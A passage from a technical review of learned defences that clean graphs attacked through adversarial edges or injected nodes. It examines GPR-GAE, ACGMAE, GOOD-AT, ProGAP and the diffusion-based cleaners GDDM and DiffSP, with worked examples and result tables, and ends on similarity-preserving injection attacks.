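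A second term, the symmetry loss, is necessary because GPR-GAE's decoder can give a different score to the same edge depending on which end comes first:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{all}}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E_{\text{all}}}\big(\hat{A}_{i\to j}-\hat{A}_{j\to i}\big)^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{restore}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{sym}}$$

where $E_{\text{all}}$ contains both genuine and inserted edges. If the two scores for an edge are 0.9 and 0.7, the squared difference is 0.04, which adds 0.008 to the total loss before averaging. The cleaner uses the mean of the two, 0.8.

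Training runs for 2,000 steps and keeps the version of the auto-encoder that best separates genuine edges from randomly inserted ones on ten validation sets. These sets contain between 0.3 and 3 times as many inserted edges as genuine ones. Neither the training nor the selection uses node labels or a simulated attack.

### Eight views of each node

The encoder has to keep a false edge from making the two nodes it connects look alike. In the earlier example, one round of averaging with twenty targets almost erased a fake node's own feature.

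GPR-GAE begins by turning each node's features into 128 numbers with a learned matrix, giving a table $H_0$. It then computes eight versions of every node, called filters and numbered from 0 to 7:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\,\tilde{A}^m H_0$$

$\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix rescaled by the nodes' degrees. Multiplying by it once replaces each node's numbers with a weighted combination of its neighbours' numbers, and multiplying by it $m$ times brings in nodes $m$ steps away. The learned coefficient $\gamma_{k,m}$ is the weight on that distance in filter $k$, and it can be negative. Filter 0 is $H_0$, and the other seven filters have 35 coefficients in total.

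If we use plain averages instead of the degree weighting, the fake node's own feature is −0.94 and its neighbours' average is 0.45. GPR-GAE can keep these two numbers separate, whereas a GCN would blend them into one. A filter with the coefficients −1 and 1 subtracts a node's own feature from its neighbours' average, which gives 1.39 for the fake node. The target has the feature 0.4 and, with one fake neighbour, a neighbourhood average of 0.115, so the filter gives −0.285, compared with 0.067 before the attack. The filter's output therefore shows that the fake node is very unlike its neighbours, and that the target is somewhat less like its own neighbours than it was before.

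For the same reason, GPR-GAE leaves out the self-loop, the artificial edge from a node to itself that a GCN uses to include the node in its own average. The separation isn't complete, since a two-step walk can return to its starting node. An attacker who can change only edges can still affect filters 1 to 7, but not filter 0.

The encoder keeps the eight versions side by side, giving 1,024 numbers per node. Adding them would reduce them to one filter, as in GPRGNN, an earlier classifier from which Lee and Park took the idea. When Lee and Park plotted the learned coefficients, these differed in sign and size between filters, even on Cora, where a single filter trained to classify nodes tends to have coefficients of the same sign. This suggests that the filters learned different patterns, though it doesn't show that each one helps to identify false edges.

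A more direct test compared encoders on two tasks, using unattacked graphs. The first was the usual task of distinguishing linked pairs of nodes from random pairs. The second was distinguishing pairs joined by a two-step path from pairs joined only by a direct edge, which is harder because both kinds are close together. GPR-GAE's encoder had the highest AUC on both tasks, ahead of GCN and two other standard designs. Unlike the others, it improved consistently when its reach was extended from two steps to seven. Extra layers in a GCN tend to make all nodes look alike, while GPR-GAE can reach further and still retain information about the immediate neighbourhood.

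### Why the decoder joins the two lists

DMGAN's decoder receives the element-by-element product of two nodes' representations, which loses information. For example, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.3 both equal 0.09, although the first two values are far apart and the other two are identical. The product also combines each number only with its counterpart in the other node's representation. It can't directly capture how the fake node's own feature differs from its neighbours' average, because both numbers belong to the same node.

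GPR-GAE joins the two lists end to end and passes all 2,048 numbers to the decoder, which reduces them to 512 with a learned matrix and a non-linear function, then to a single score. The decoder can compare one node's features with the other's neighbourhood, or either node with its own neighbourhood. Its structure does not favour similar pairs, but it could still learn to favour them because most genuine edges in a citation network join similar papers.

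This flexibility requires more computation. The matrix that reduces 2,048 numbers to 512 contains about a million weights, and applying it to one edge takes about 125 times as many multiplications as scoring an edge with DMGAN's decoder, if the decoder has the size assumed earlier. The order of the two nodes also matters now, which is why the symmetry loss is used.

### Cleaning in several passes

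DMGAN deletes edges in a single pass, so every mistake is final. GPR-GAE instead adjusts the weight of each edge and runs again on the adjusted graph. If $A^{(t)}$ holds the edge weights after $t$ passes and $\hat{A}^{(t)}$ the scores that the network computes from them, the update is

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\big(\hat{A}^{(t)} - A^{(t)}\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an edge starts with weight 1 and the network scores it 0.2 on every pass. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its weight falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225 over five passes, while with $\alpha = 1$ it falls to 0.2 on the first pass. Lee and Park use $\alpha = 1$, so each pass replaces the old weights with the new scores. Cleaning stops when the total change falls below a thousandth of the size of the weights, or after five passes.

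Even with $\alpha = 1$, another pass can help because the network scores the edges again using a less corrupted neighbourhood. The target's neighbourhood average was 0.467 before the attack and 0.115 after it. If the first pass gives each of the target's three genuine edges a weight of 0.9 and the malicious edge a weight of 0.3, the weighted average rises to 0.326, much closer to the original value. On Cora, accuracy under attack rose with each pass and then levelled off for all four step sizes that Lee and Park tried.

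Errors can compound in the same way. If the first pass gives a genuine but unusual edge a low weight, the nodes at its ends share less information on the next pass and may look even less related. The weights can also leave the range used in training. No visible edge in training weighs more than three times as much as another, but after one pass, an edge with a score of 0.9 weighs nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1.

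GPR-GAE doesn't round its final edge weights to 0 or 1, so the classifier uses them as they are to take weighted averages. In the first example of an attack, two fake neighbours changed a target's prediction from class A to class B. If GPR-GAE gives their edges a weight of 0.1 and the three genuine edges 0.9, while the target's own feature keeps a weight of 1, the average is 0.38 and the prediction is class A again. With twenty fake neighbours at the same weight, however, the average would be −0.04 and the prediction would be class B, whereas a hard cut-off at 0.3 would have removed all twenty.

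The stated running time grows with the number of edges in the graph, not the number of possible node pairs, so GPR-GAE evidently scores only edges already in the graph it receives. Although it is trained to "restore" graphs, it can't bring back a genuine edge that an attacker has deleted.

### When the weights stop changing

Lee and Park prove that repeated cleaning settles on a stable graph if the network is a contraction. A contraction is a function that always brings two inputs closer together, at least by some fixed factor. If one application of the network multiplies the distance between any two graphs by at most $L < 1$, one update multiplies it by at most

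$$1 - \alpha(1 - L)$$

which is also below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions, the updates then converge to a single graph that another pass would leave unchanged. The formula also shows why a step size of 1 is attractive. With $L = 0.46$, five passes reduce the distance to that final graph to about 2% of what it was, while with $\alpha = 0.3$ about 41% would remain.

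The theorem assumes that the network is a contraction near the clean graph. Lee and Park argue that ideal training would make it one, because the network learns to return the clean graph when given either that graph or one close to it. But the network's scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't return a clean graph exactly. The theorem also needs every pass to stay within the region where the network is a contraction, and a strongly attacked graph may start outside that region.

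To check the assumption, they made 100 pairs of corrupted graphs by inserting random edges into the test graph. They ran the network once on each graph and, for each pair, divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. The largest ratio was 0.28 on CiteSeer, 0.46 on Cora-ML and between those values on the other four datasets. These are the largest ratios in a random sample, so the true constant could be higher, and an attacker doesn't choose edges at random.

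The ratio is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Suppose two corrupted graphs each contain 100 random edges that the other lacks, the cleaner scores all of these edges 0.4, and the scores of the genuine edges do not change. The ratio is then exactly 0.4, because each random edge adds 1 to the difference between the inputs and 0.4 to the difference between the outputs. A low ratio may therefore show little more than that the cleaner gives random edges low scores, as it was trained to do. Malicious edges that scored 0.9 would give a ratio of at least 0.9, and changes in the scores of other edges could raise it above 1.

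Convergence to a stable graph also doesn't imply convergence to the right one. For example, a rule that multiplies an edge's weight by 0.5 and adds 0.3 is a contraction with $L = 0.5$. A weight that starts at 1 falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on towards 0.6, and a weight that starts at 0 rises towards the same value. This happens whether the edge is genuine and should weigh 1 or malicious and should weigh 0. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether GPR-GAE's final graph is close to the clean one.

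### Transfer attacks on three citation networks

Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with other cleaners under PRBCD, an attack that uses gradients to search randomly chosen blocks of possible edges for the most damaging changes. They computed the attack against a plain GCN and then gave the attacked graph to each defence. This comparison favours cleaners in general because the attack did not account for them. Lee and Park separately tested attackers who know the cleaner.

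The budgets 0.25 and 0.5 cap the number of changed edges as a fraction of the target nodes' edges. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPR-GAE cleans the graph for a GCN. GOOD-AT is an earlier cleaner trained on simulated attacks, and EvenNet is a classifier that ignores neighbours at odd distances.

| Dataset and budget | None (GCN) | Jaccard pruning | Low-rank (SVD) | GOOD-AT | EvenNet | GPR-GAE |
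|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, clean | 71.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| CiteSeer, 0.25 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| CiteSeer, 0.5 | 25.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.4 |
| PubMed, clean | 75.1 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| PubMed, 0.25 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| PubMed, 0.5 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| OGB-arXiv, clean | 70.8 | 67.6 | out of memory | out of memory | 66.2 | 69.1 |
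| OGB-arXiv, 0.25 | 43.1 | 43.9 | – | – | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| OGB-arXiv, 0.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | – | – | 39.0 | 42.3 |

On CiteSeer, the heavier attack lowers the undefended GCN's accuracy by 46.2 points, and GPR-GAE recovers 41.1 of them. On PubMed, it recovers 47.9 of 51.0 points. GPR-GAE loses almost no accuracy on the clean graphs, while GOOD-AT loses 3.4 points on CiteSeer and 2.1 on PubMed and is also less accurate under attack.

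These attacks change few edges. CiteSeer has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, and the test set holds a tenth of the nodes. If the attack targets the test nodes, a budget of 0.5 allows about 183 changes, or fewer than one per test node. The training procedure inserts about thirty times as many false edges into a graph of that size. The attack does so much damage because its edges are well chosen. GPR-GAE evidently gives most of them low weights, although it was trained only on random ones.

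On OGB-arXiv, by far the largest of the three graphs, GPR-GAE still has the highest accuracy under attack, but its accuracy falls from 69.1% to 42.3% at the heavier budget. It recovers 9.2 of the 37.7 points that the GCN loses, or about a quarter, and leads EvenNet by 3.3 points. Lee and Park present the experiment as evidence that their method scales to large graphs. It does run where GOOD-AT and the low-rank defence run out of memory, but it loses most of the protection it gave on the smaller graphs.

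Several things could be responsible. Papers in OGB-arXiv have only 128 features each, compared with 3,703 in CiteSeer, so filter 0 gets less information. Linked papers also share a label less often (65% of the time, compared with 73% in CiteSeer and 80% in PubMed). To save memory, training on this graph uses 1% of the edges at each step, and Lee and Park raised the masking rate to 50%. They didn't vary these factors one at a time. Results on PubMed were excellent with 500 features, so a low number of features is at most part of the explanation.

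### Two later reruns that disagree

Two groups proposing rival cleaners have since run GPR-GAE themselves, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, and Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*. Both used Metattack to change up to 25% of the edges. In both cases, this was a poisoning attack, whereas Lee and Park designed GPR-GAE for evasion. The results, again in percent, are hard to reconcile:

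| Dataset | Jia and colleagues: GCN, attacked | Jia and colleagues: GPR-GAE, clean | GPR-GAE, attacked | Xue and colleagues: GPR-GAE, clean | GPR-GAE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.1 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| CiteSeer | 57.6 | 72.2 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| PubMed | 46.1 | 85.1 | 48.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 |

Jia and colleagues find that GPR-GAE keeps its accuracy on clean graphs but offers almost no protection against attack, beating the undefended GCN by two or three points. Xue and colleagues find that the attack hardly affects GPR-GAE, but that its accuracy on clean Cora is only 66.1%, compared with 78% to 83% for five other published defences. The accuracies the two groups report for GPR-GAE on attacked PubMed differ by almost 36 points.

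A likely reason for the poor protection in the first set of results is that GPR-GAE is trained to restore its training graph, including any malicious edges already in it. This would happen if Jia and colleagues trained the cleaner on the attacked graph, as is usual in poisoning experiments. The flat results of Xue and colleagues would make more sense if they had trained their cleaner on a clean graph, but that wouldn't explain its low accuracy on clean Cora. Neither group had much reason to tune a competing method carefully. Like DMGAN, GPR-GAE needs a training graph that the defender can trust.

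Both groups also found GPR-GAE fairly slow. On PubMed, Jia and colleagues measured 24.6 seconds for cleaning and 200 steps of classifier training, versus 2.3 seconds for a GCN alone. Xue and colleagues measured 53.5 seconds on the same dataset, though the low-rank defence took 169.5 seconds.

### No test with injected nodes

All three groups attacked GPR-GAE by changing edges between existing nodes, and no published test seems to add fake nodes. Its results therefore can't be compared with DRAGON's, and there are reasons to expect them to differ when fake nodes are injected.

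The encoder's most reliable evidence against an edge attack is filter 0, which changes to edges can't affect. But an attacker who injects a node chooses its features and so controls filter 0 for that node. The edges inserted during training always join two real nodes, so the network never learns to score an edge to a node with extreme or invented features. Injection attacks may also add many more malicious edges. The lightest attack in DRAGON's tests on grb-cora allowed 3.4 malicious edges per test node, about four times as many as the heavier attack on CiteSeer, and the weights that GPR-GAE leaves on such edges add up.

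On the other hand, the encoder should be good at detecting a carelessly made fake node, because the node's features clash with those of its neighbours. GPR-GAE keeps the two sets of features separate, whereas DMGAN's single GCN layer blends them. Training also excludes the test nodes, so the network already has to weight the edges of nodes that were absent from training. To find out which of these effects is stronger, one could run GPR-GAE on grb-cora under the FGSM attack that Yuan and colleagues used and record the weights it gives to malicious and genuine edges.

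## Other learned ways to clean a graph

A cleaner's training data affects what it can recognise. DMGAN learns from genuine edges that have been hidden, and GPR-GAE learns from random false edges. Neither trains on an attack. Other groups have trained models on the attacked graph itself, on simulated attacks, or on clean graphs that they gradually turn into noise.

### Auto-encoders that learn from a corrupted graph

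DefenseVGAE (2020) was an early attempt to protect a classifier with an auto-encoder. It trains a variational model like Kipf and Welling's to reconstruct the graph, and the classifier then uses the reconstruction instead of the original. Like GPR-GAE, it is trained to reproduce any malicious edges already in its training graph, so it can help against poisoning only if those edges fit the patterns in the rest of the graph too poorly for the model to learn them. SPMGAE reduces this problem by pruning the graph first, but it still trains on any malicious edges the pruning misses.

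*Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks* (Shen, Shen and Pan, 2025) presents ACGMAE, a model for graphs in which an attacker has corrupted the features as well as the edges. ACGMAE replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with a learned placeholder and is trained to reconstruct the originals. To simulate an attack on features, it also changes some feature values from 1 to 0, using the gradient of the reconstruction error to choose the most harmful changes. Another loss trains it to reconstruct the edges of the attacked graph.

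To limit the influence of malicious edges, ACGMAE builds a second graph that links each node to the nodes with the most similar features. It trains the encoder to give each node similar representations in both graphs. It also pulls together the representations of nodes that share an edge, but less strongly if they seem to belong to different clusters. Let $R_i$ list the probabilities that node $i$ belongs to each cluster. The strength of the pull between nodes $i$ and $j$ is then

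$$S_{ij} = \frac{R_i \cdot R_j}{\lVert R_i\rVert\,\lVert R_j\rVert}$$

With two clusters, nodes with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a strength of 0.99. If the second node's probabilities were (0.2, 0.8), the strength would be 0.35.

These strengths affect only the training loss. The trained encoder still passes messages along every edge of the attacked graph and outputs a vector for each node, from which a logistic regression predicts the label. ACGMAE is not strictly a cleaner, because it removes no edges and only tries to make the vectors less sensitive to malicious ones.

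Shen and colleagues tested it with Metattack changing 25% of the edges, with random feature noise at a rate of 50%, and with both together. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Edges | Features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 82.2 | 66.4 | 62.6 | 58.1 |
| Cora, ACGMAE | 85.0 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 74.6 |
| PubMed, GCN | 86.3 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 62.6 |
| PubMed, ACGMAE | 85.4 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 65.7 |

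On Cora, the improvement is large under every attack. On PubMed, ACGMAE handles noisy features well but beats the GCN by only one point when the attack changes edges, which is the most important case for comparing it with a method that cleans the graph. The feature noise is also easier to resist than a real attack of the same size, because it is drawn at random from a normal distribution rather than chosen to mislead the model.

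Defences that rely on clean features do much worse when those features are corrupted. STABLE, which repairs the graph using learned representations, scored 77.4% on Cora when only the edges were attacked. When the features were noisy too, it scored 48.1%, ten points below the undefended GCN. ACGMAE's additions gain 8.8 points on Cora under the combined attack, and 6.4 of those come from the contrast between the two graphs. On CiteSeer, the simulated feature damage contributes more, accounting for 7.0 of the 12.7 points gained.

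### Learning from simulated attacks

A defender who has a clean graph can attack it and record which edges the attack added, so the correct label for each edge is known. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this idea in GOOD-AT, which they present in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*. They share Lee and Park's doubts about ordinary adversarial training and argue that it can make a classifier learn incorrect information. GOOD-AT instead trains classifiers on generated malicious edges and treats attacks as an out-of-distribution detection problem, which means recognizing inputs unlike the normal data.

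The earlier example of a citation network with seven topics can show what realistic negatives add. There, 80% of genuine citations joined papers on the same topic, and a model trained against random pairs gave every citation between topics a score of 0.19. Suppose that half of the genuine citations between topics involve a paper with few edges, and that the same is true of random pairs between topics. Random negatives then teach the model nothing about degree. Now suppose a simulated attack only joins papers on different topics, and that 90% of its edges involve a paper with few edges. An ideal detector trained on this attack would give these scores:

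| Type of edge | Trained on random pairs | Trained on the simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Different topics, a paper with few edges | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Different topics, both well connected | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, the detector trained on the attack would keep half of the genuine citations between topics, while the detector trained on random pairs would delete them all. But the first detector would also keep a malicious edge between two well-connected papers on different topics, which the second would delete. The first would also give every edge within a topic a probability of 1 of being genuine, even if an attacker had added it, because the simulated attack contained no such edges. Training on one attack makes a detector more precise against that attack but can make it worse against another.

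The published results don't show how serious this is. GPR-GAE, trained on random edges, did better than GOOD-AT in Lee and Park's tests, so attack examples are not essential. But the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training data alone.

### Taking a detector to another graph

ProGAP, which Xue and colleagues presented in 2026, trains its detector on one graph and uses it on others. They attack a large clean graph with PGD, and label each edge 0 if the attack inserted it and 1 if it was there before. Part of the detector is a GCN. For each edge, a small network receives the GCN's representations of both nodes, together with their raw features so that some evidence is free of contamination, and produces a score $t_{uv}$. The other part is the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the raw features. A learned weight $\alpha$ combines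 them:

$$d_{uv} = \alpha\, t_{uv} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{uv}$$

If $t_{uv}$ is 0.2, $s_{uv}$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the combined score is 0.32. ProGAP deletes edges whose combined score is below a cut-off. Xue and colleagues describe $t_{uv}$ as the probability that an edge is adversarial, but their labels and deletion rule require a high score to mean a genuine edge.

On a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector's parameters fixed and learns two short vectors called prompts. It adds the first to the features of nodes in poorly connected parts of the graph and the second to the features of nodes in parts where neighbours have little in common, since attacks tend to exploit both. A node counts as low-degree if its degree is below $\mu_d - H\sigma_d$, where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees and $H$ is the average feature similarity of linked nodes. With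 a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and a similarity of 0.2, a low-degree node has fewer than three edges. The first prompt is added to nodes whose neighbours are mostly low-degree. ProGAP adjusts the prompts to improve classification on the new graph, so it needs some node labels there. A network that ignores edges provides extra labels for nodes it classifies with confidence.

This arrangement is well suited to defending against poisoning attacks, because the clean training graph doesn't have to be the one under attack. When Metattack changed 50% of the edges in CoraML, a GCN scored 38.9%. ProGAP scored 77.3% with a detector trained on PubMed, another citation network, and 76.2% and 74.3% with detectors trained on Amazon's Computers and Photo product networks. A detector trained on attacks against one graph evidently also works on quite different data.

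ProGAP's detector also works against attacks it was not trained on. It was trained on PubMed using only the PGD attack, then tested on CiteSeer with a quarter of the edges changed. ProGAP scored 70.9% under Metattack, 70.1% under GraD and 69.8% under a heuristic attack, while a plain GCN scored 57.5%, 53.8% and 60.1%. All four attacks, including PGD, change edges between existing nodes, so these results are only weak evidence of how ProGAP would handle fake nodes with invented features.

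Two of the results look like copying errors. With the Computers detector, accuracy on CiteSeer under the heavier Metattack is 73.97%, which is higher than the 73.15% without an attack and identical to a result for Cora, including the standard deviation. A PubMed result also repeats one for CoraML. Neither result affects the comparisons above.

ProGAP's accuracy depends mostly on using both parts of the detector together. On Cora under the lighter Metattack, the full system scores 77.4%, but it falls to 62.8% without the GCN score and 65.7% without the feature similarity. Leaving out either prompt lowers accuracy by only two or three points. On PubMed, Xue and colleagues measured a total running time of 10.1 seconds, compared with 13.1 for the fastest competitor. They say ProGAP is faster because it doesn't need to generate attacks on each new graph, so the time probably excludes the original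 training.

### Removing edges and putting them back

Diffusion models are best known for generating images. To train one, the defender adds noise to a clean example in many small steps until little or nothing of it is left, and a network learns to undo one step at a time. Applying the network repeatedly to pure noise then produces a new example that resembles the training data. But a defender needs a cleaned version of a particular graph, such as a citation network, rather than a new, plausible one, so both of the following methods need some way of keeping the result close to the input.

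He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Defense Diffusion Model*, use the simplest kind of noise, which is deleting edges. At step $t$, each remaining edge disappears with probability $\beta_t$, until the graph is empty. In reverse, the model decides which nodes should regain an edge and then which of those nodes to link. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the share of edges that survive the first $t$ steps. A node that is still missing $m$ edges regains at least one when the model reverses step $t$ with probability

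$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\beta_t\,\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)^{m}$$

The fraction is the chance that a missing edge disappeared at exactly step $t$. If each step deletes 10% of the edges, 90% survive one step and 81% survive two. When the model reverses the second step, the fraction is 0.09/0.19, or 0.47, and a node missing three edges has an 85% chance of regaining at least one.

The model, GDDM for short, cleans a graph by starting with no edges and rebuilding the graph step by step. After each step, it discards every edge that was not in the attacked graph, so, like DMGAN, it can only delete edges from the attacked graph. Without this restriction, accuracy on Cora was 32.49% at all five strengths of an untargeted attack, which suggests that the rebuilt graphs contained almost no useful information.

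The diffusion network uses degrees and connections, not node features. It can therefore detect an odd pattern of connections, but not a mismatch in content, such as a biology paper linked to a physics paper. Features matter only in a final step, which follows a fixed rule much like Jaccard pruning and removes the edges whose ends differ most, provided that at least one end has a low degree. This step adds one to three points on Cora. The network's targets for how many edges each node should regain also come from the attacked graph, so an injected node with twenty malicious edges would have a target of twenty.

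When an attack targets particular nodes, GDDM rebuilds only the edges of those nodes. The next table gives accuracy in percent on the targeted nodes after Nettack made five changes around each one.

| Dataset | GCN | GDDM rebuilding the whole graph | GDDM rebuilding only the targets' edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.6 | 62.1 | 78.7 |
| CiteSeer | 43.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| PubMed | 65.8 | 77.4 | 86.9 |

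On Cora, nearly all of the benefit depends on knowing which nodes the attacker chose, and a defender usually won't know this. On both Cora and CiteSeer, He et al. train the diffusion model on the clean graph and then test it against poisoning. But as Zheng et al. argued, a defender who has the clean graph could simply train the classifier on it.

This objection doesn't apply to the PubMed results, because the diffusion model used there was trained on Cora. The model uses degrees rather than features, so it works on a new graph without adjustment if the degrees in both graphs follow a similar pattern. A model trained on QM9, a collection of small molecules, reached 69.7% on PubMed, compared with 86.9% for the one trained on Cora.

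### Cleaning without assumptions about similarity

In *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues object to defences that assume that neighbours are similar or that graphs have low rank. Their model, DiffSP, learns only from clean graphs, and its noise both adds and removes edges. At each stage, a pair of nodes keeps its original state with probability $\bar\alpha$. Otherwise, the model redraws the state at random, with the probability of an edge equal to the clean graph's edge density. With $\bar\alpha = 0.6$, a graph the size of grb-cora would lose about 2,060 of its 5,148 edges and gain about as many random ones.

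Adding this much noise everywhere would destroy a lot of genuine structure, so DiffSP adds more where it suspects an attack. For each node, it finds the $k$ nearest nodes in the classifier's last hidden layer, at distances $r_1$ to $r_k$, and computes

$$\Gamma = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Luo and colleagues estimate each node's local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of nearby points grows with distance. A node with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a value of 1.7. A node with neighbours at distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 has a value of 8.5, because it has no close neighbours and then several at almost the same distance. They expect attacked nodes to resemble the second, and they multiply the values of two nodes to decide how much noise the pair should get. An unusual node that has not been attacked could also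 score highly, which would put its genuine edges at greater risk.

The reverse process can create edges that were in neither the clean graph nor the attacked one. To keep the graph from drifting too far, DiffSP adjusts it at every step so that it shares more information with the attacked graph. The reasoning is that an attack changes only a few edges, so the clean graph must be close to the attacked one. Too strong an adjustment brings malicious edges back, and accuracy did fall at the highest settings. Luo and colleagues want the adjustment to weaken as the graph becomes cleaner, but their printed formula divides it by the amount of noise, which would strengthen it towards the end.

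The same reasoning would fail in DRAGON's experiments on grb-cora, where 34% to 72% of the edges could be malicious, because the attacked graph would be a poor guide to the clean one. Luo and colleagues tested only attacks that add no nodes and change a graph by up to 30% of its edges.

Under PRBCD with a budget of 10% of the edges, DiffSP raised accuracy from 55.6% to 75.1% on Cora and from 45.1% to 64.4% on CiteSeer. The results on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs without node features, are the best argument for avoiding assumptions about similarity. Over three targeted attacks, GNNGuard averaged 51.1% there, below the undefended GCN's 73.3%, while DiffSP averaged 89.2%.

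DiffSP does less well when the added edges are not very harmful. On Photo, it scored 84.6% after an attack that added edges at random, compared with 85.4% for a GCN without any defence. It also scored a point lower than the GCN under DICE, which removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of these edges look plausible and mislead the model, but that is an odd description of edges chosen to join different classes. Alternatively, the attacks may have done so little damage that DiffSP's own mistakes outweighed it.

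### The price of diffusion

DiffSP scores every possible pair of nodes, so its running time grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of nodes. Six steps were enough in the node classification tests. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, PubMed 194 million and grb-aminer 218 billion. He et al. report that DiffSP ran out of memory on PubMed.

GDDM saves time by comparing only the nodes that regain edges in the current step. If it rebuilt Cora's 5,278 edges in 100 equal steps, each step would involve at most 106 nodes and about 5,600 pairs. One pass through the training data on Cora took 2.45 seconds for GDDM, 23.64 seconds for DiffSP and 0.009 seconds for Jaccard pruning. GDDM can also reuse a model trained on a small graph, but it must still rebuild each incoming graph over many steps, whereas DMGAN scores every edge once.

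The accuracy figures in these papers can't be used to rank the methods, because some attacks corrupt the training graph and others only the test graph, the attack budgets differ, and GDDM's targeted tests use only nodes with more than ten edges. It is easier to compare the conditions under which each method was tested. The table includes DMGAN and GPR-GAE for reference.

| Method | What it learns from | Needs examples of attacks? | Largest graph tested for node classification | Tested with injected nodes? |
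|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMGAN | Hidden edges of a clean graph and random pairs | No | grb-aminer, 659,574 nodes | Yes |
| GPR-GAE | A clean graph with random edges inserted | No | OGB-arXiv, 169,343 nodes | No |
| ACGMAE | Masked features and the edges of the attacked graph | No, but it simulates damaged features | PubMed, 19,717 nodes | No |
| GOOD-AT | Generated malicious edges | Yes | PubMed, in Lee and Park's tests | Not in those tests |
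| ProGAP | A graph attacked with PGD, then some labels on the new graph | Yes | PubMed, 19,717 nodes | No |
| GDDM | A clean graph that loses its edges step by step | No | PubMed, 19,717 nodes | No |
| DiffSP | A clean graph with edges removed and added at random | No | Photo, 7,487 nodes | No |

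## Malicious edges that look ordinary

Most of the attacks described so far produced edges unlike the genuine ones, which made the cleaner's task easier. An attacker who expects a defender to prune dissimilar neighbours can instead give the fake nodes features close to those of their targets, although each node then does less damage. Chen and colleagues studied how much an attacker gains from this, in theory and in experiments on 38 models.

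### Why strong injection attacks are easy to prune

Their argument starts from the proof, described earlier, that injection can do at least as much damage as edge modification, because a fake node $w$ joined to $u$ and $v$ can stand in for an added edge between them. In a GCN with one layer and no non-linear function, the fake node has the same effect on $u$ as the added edge if

$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\;X_v$$

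where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$, counting a self-loop. If $v$ has three edges, $d_v$ is 4 and the fake node needs the features of $v$ multiplied by 0.77. This scaling doesn't change the direction of the feature vector, so by cosine similarity $w$ starts out exactly as similar to the target as $v$ is. The theorem assumes a fixed model, a graph without isolated nodes, a budget that is small compared with the graph, and attackers who make the best possible use of it.

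The attacker then makes the features more harmful, but this never raises the similarity between $w$ and the target, so the endpoints of the malicious edge are no more similar than those of the added edge it replaced. A defender who prunes edges by similarity will therefore catch the malicious edge whenever they would have caught the added edge, and sometimes when they would have missed the added edge.

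The second theorem applies this to a particular defender, who deletes every edge whose similarity is at or below the lowest value found in the clean graph. Against this defender, the injection attack does no more damage than the modification attack it came from. The assumptions are much stronger than in the first theorem, since each node's features must encode only its class. With $C$ classes, two nodes then have a similarity of 1 if they share a class and $-1/(C-1)$ if they do not, which is −0.17 for seven topics. If even one genuine citation joins papers on different topics, the threshold is −0.17 and the defender deletes every genuine citation between topics. The theorem does not account for these deletions because it only compares two attacks on the same defender.

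Chen and colleagues' proof also includes little discussion of the case where both malicious edges stay above the threshold. They call this case unlikely because the attacker could still make the fake node more harmful. But an attacker who knows about the threshold has a good reason to stop before reaching it.

Another of their results shows which targets make this difficult. For one fake node linked to one target $u$, under the same idealised features, the attack changes the prediction only if

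$$s \le -\frac{a\,(h + b\,m)}{\sqrt{1 + 1/d}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the fake node and the target, $d$ is the target's degree, $h$ is its homophily, $m$ is the margin by which a classifier that ignores edges gets it right, and $a$ and $b$ are normalising factors. To mislead the model about a typical, confidently classified node, the attacker needs a fake node that stands out more.

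### Adding similarity to the attacker's objective

Chen and colleagues call an attack homophily-unnoticeable if it keeps the distribution of homophily over the graph's nodes within a set distance of the original. They found that a hard limit on each edge was no use to an attacker who optimises only for damage, because it would rule out all the malicious edges. Their harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) instead rewards similarity during the optimisation:

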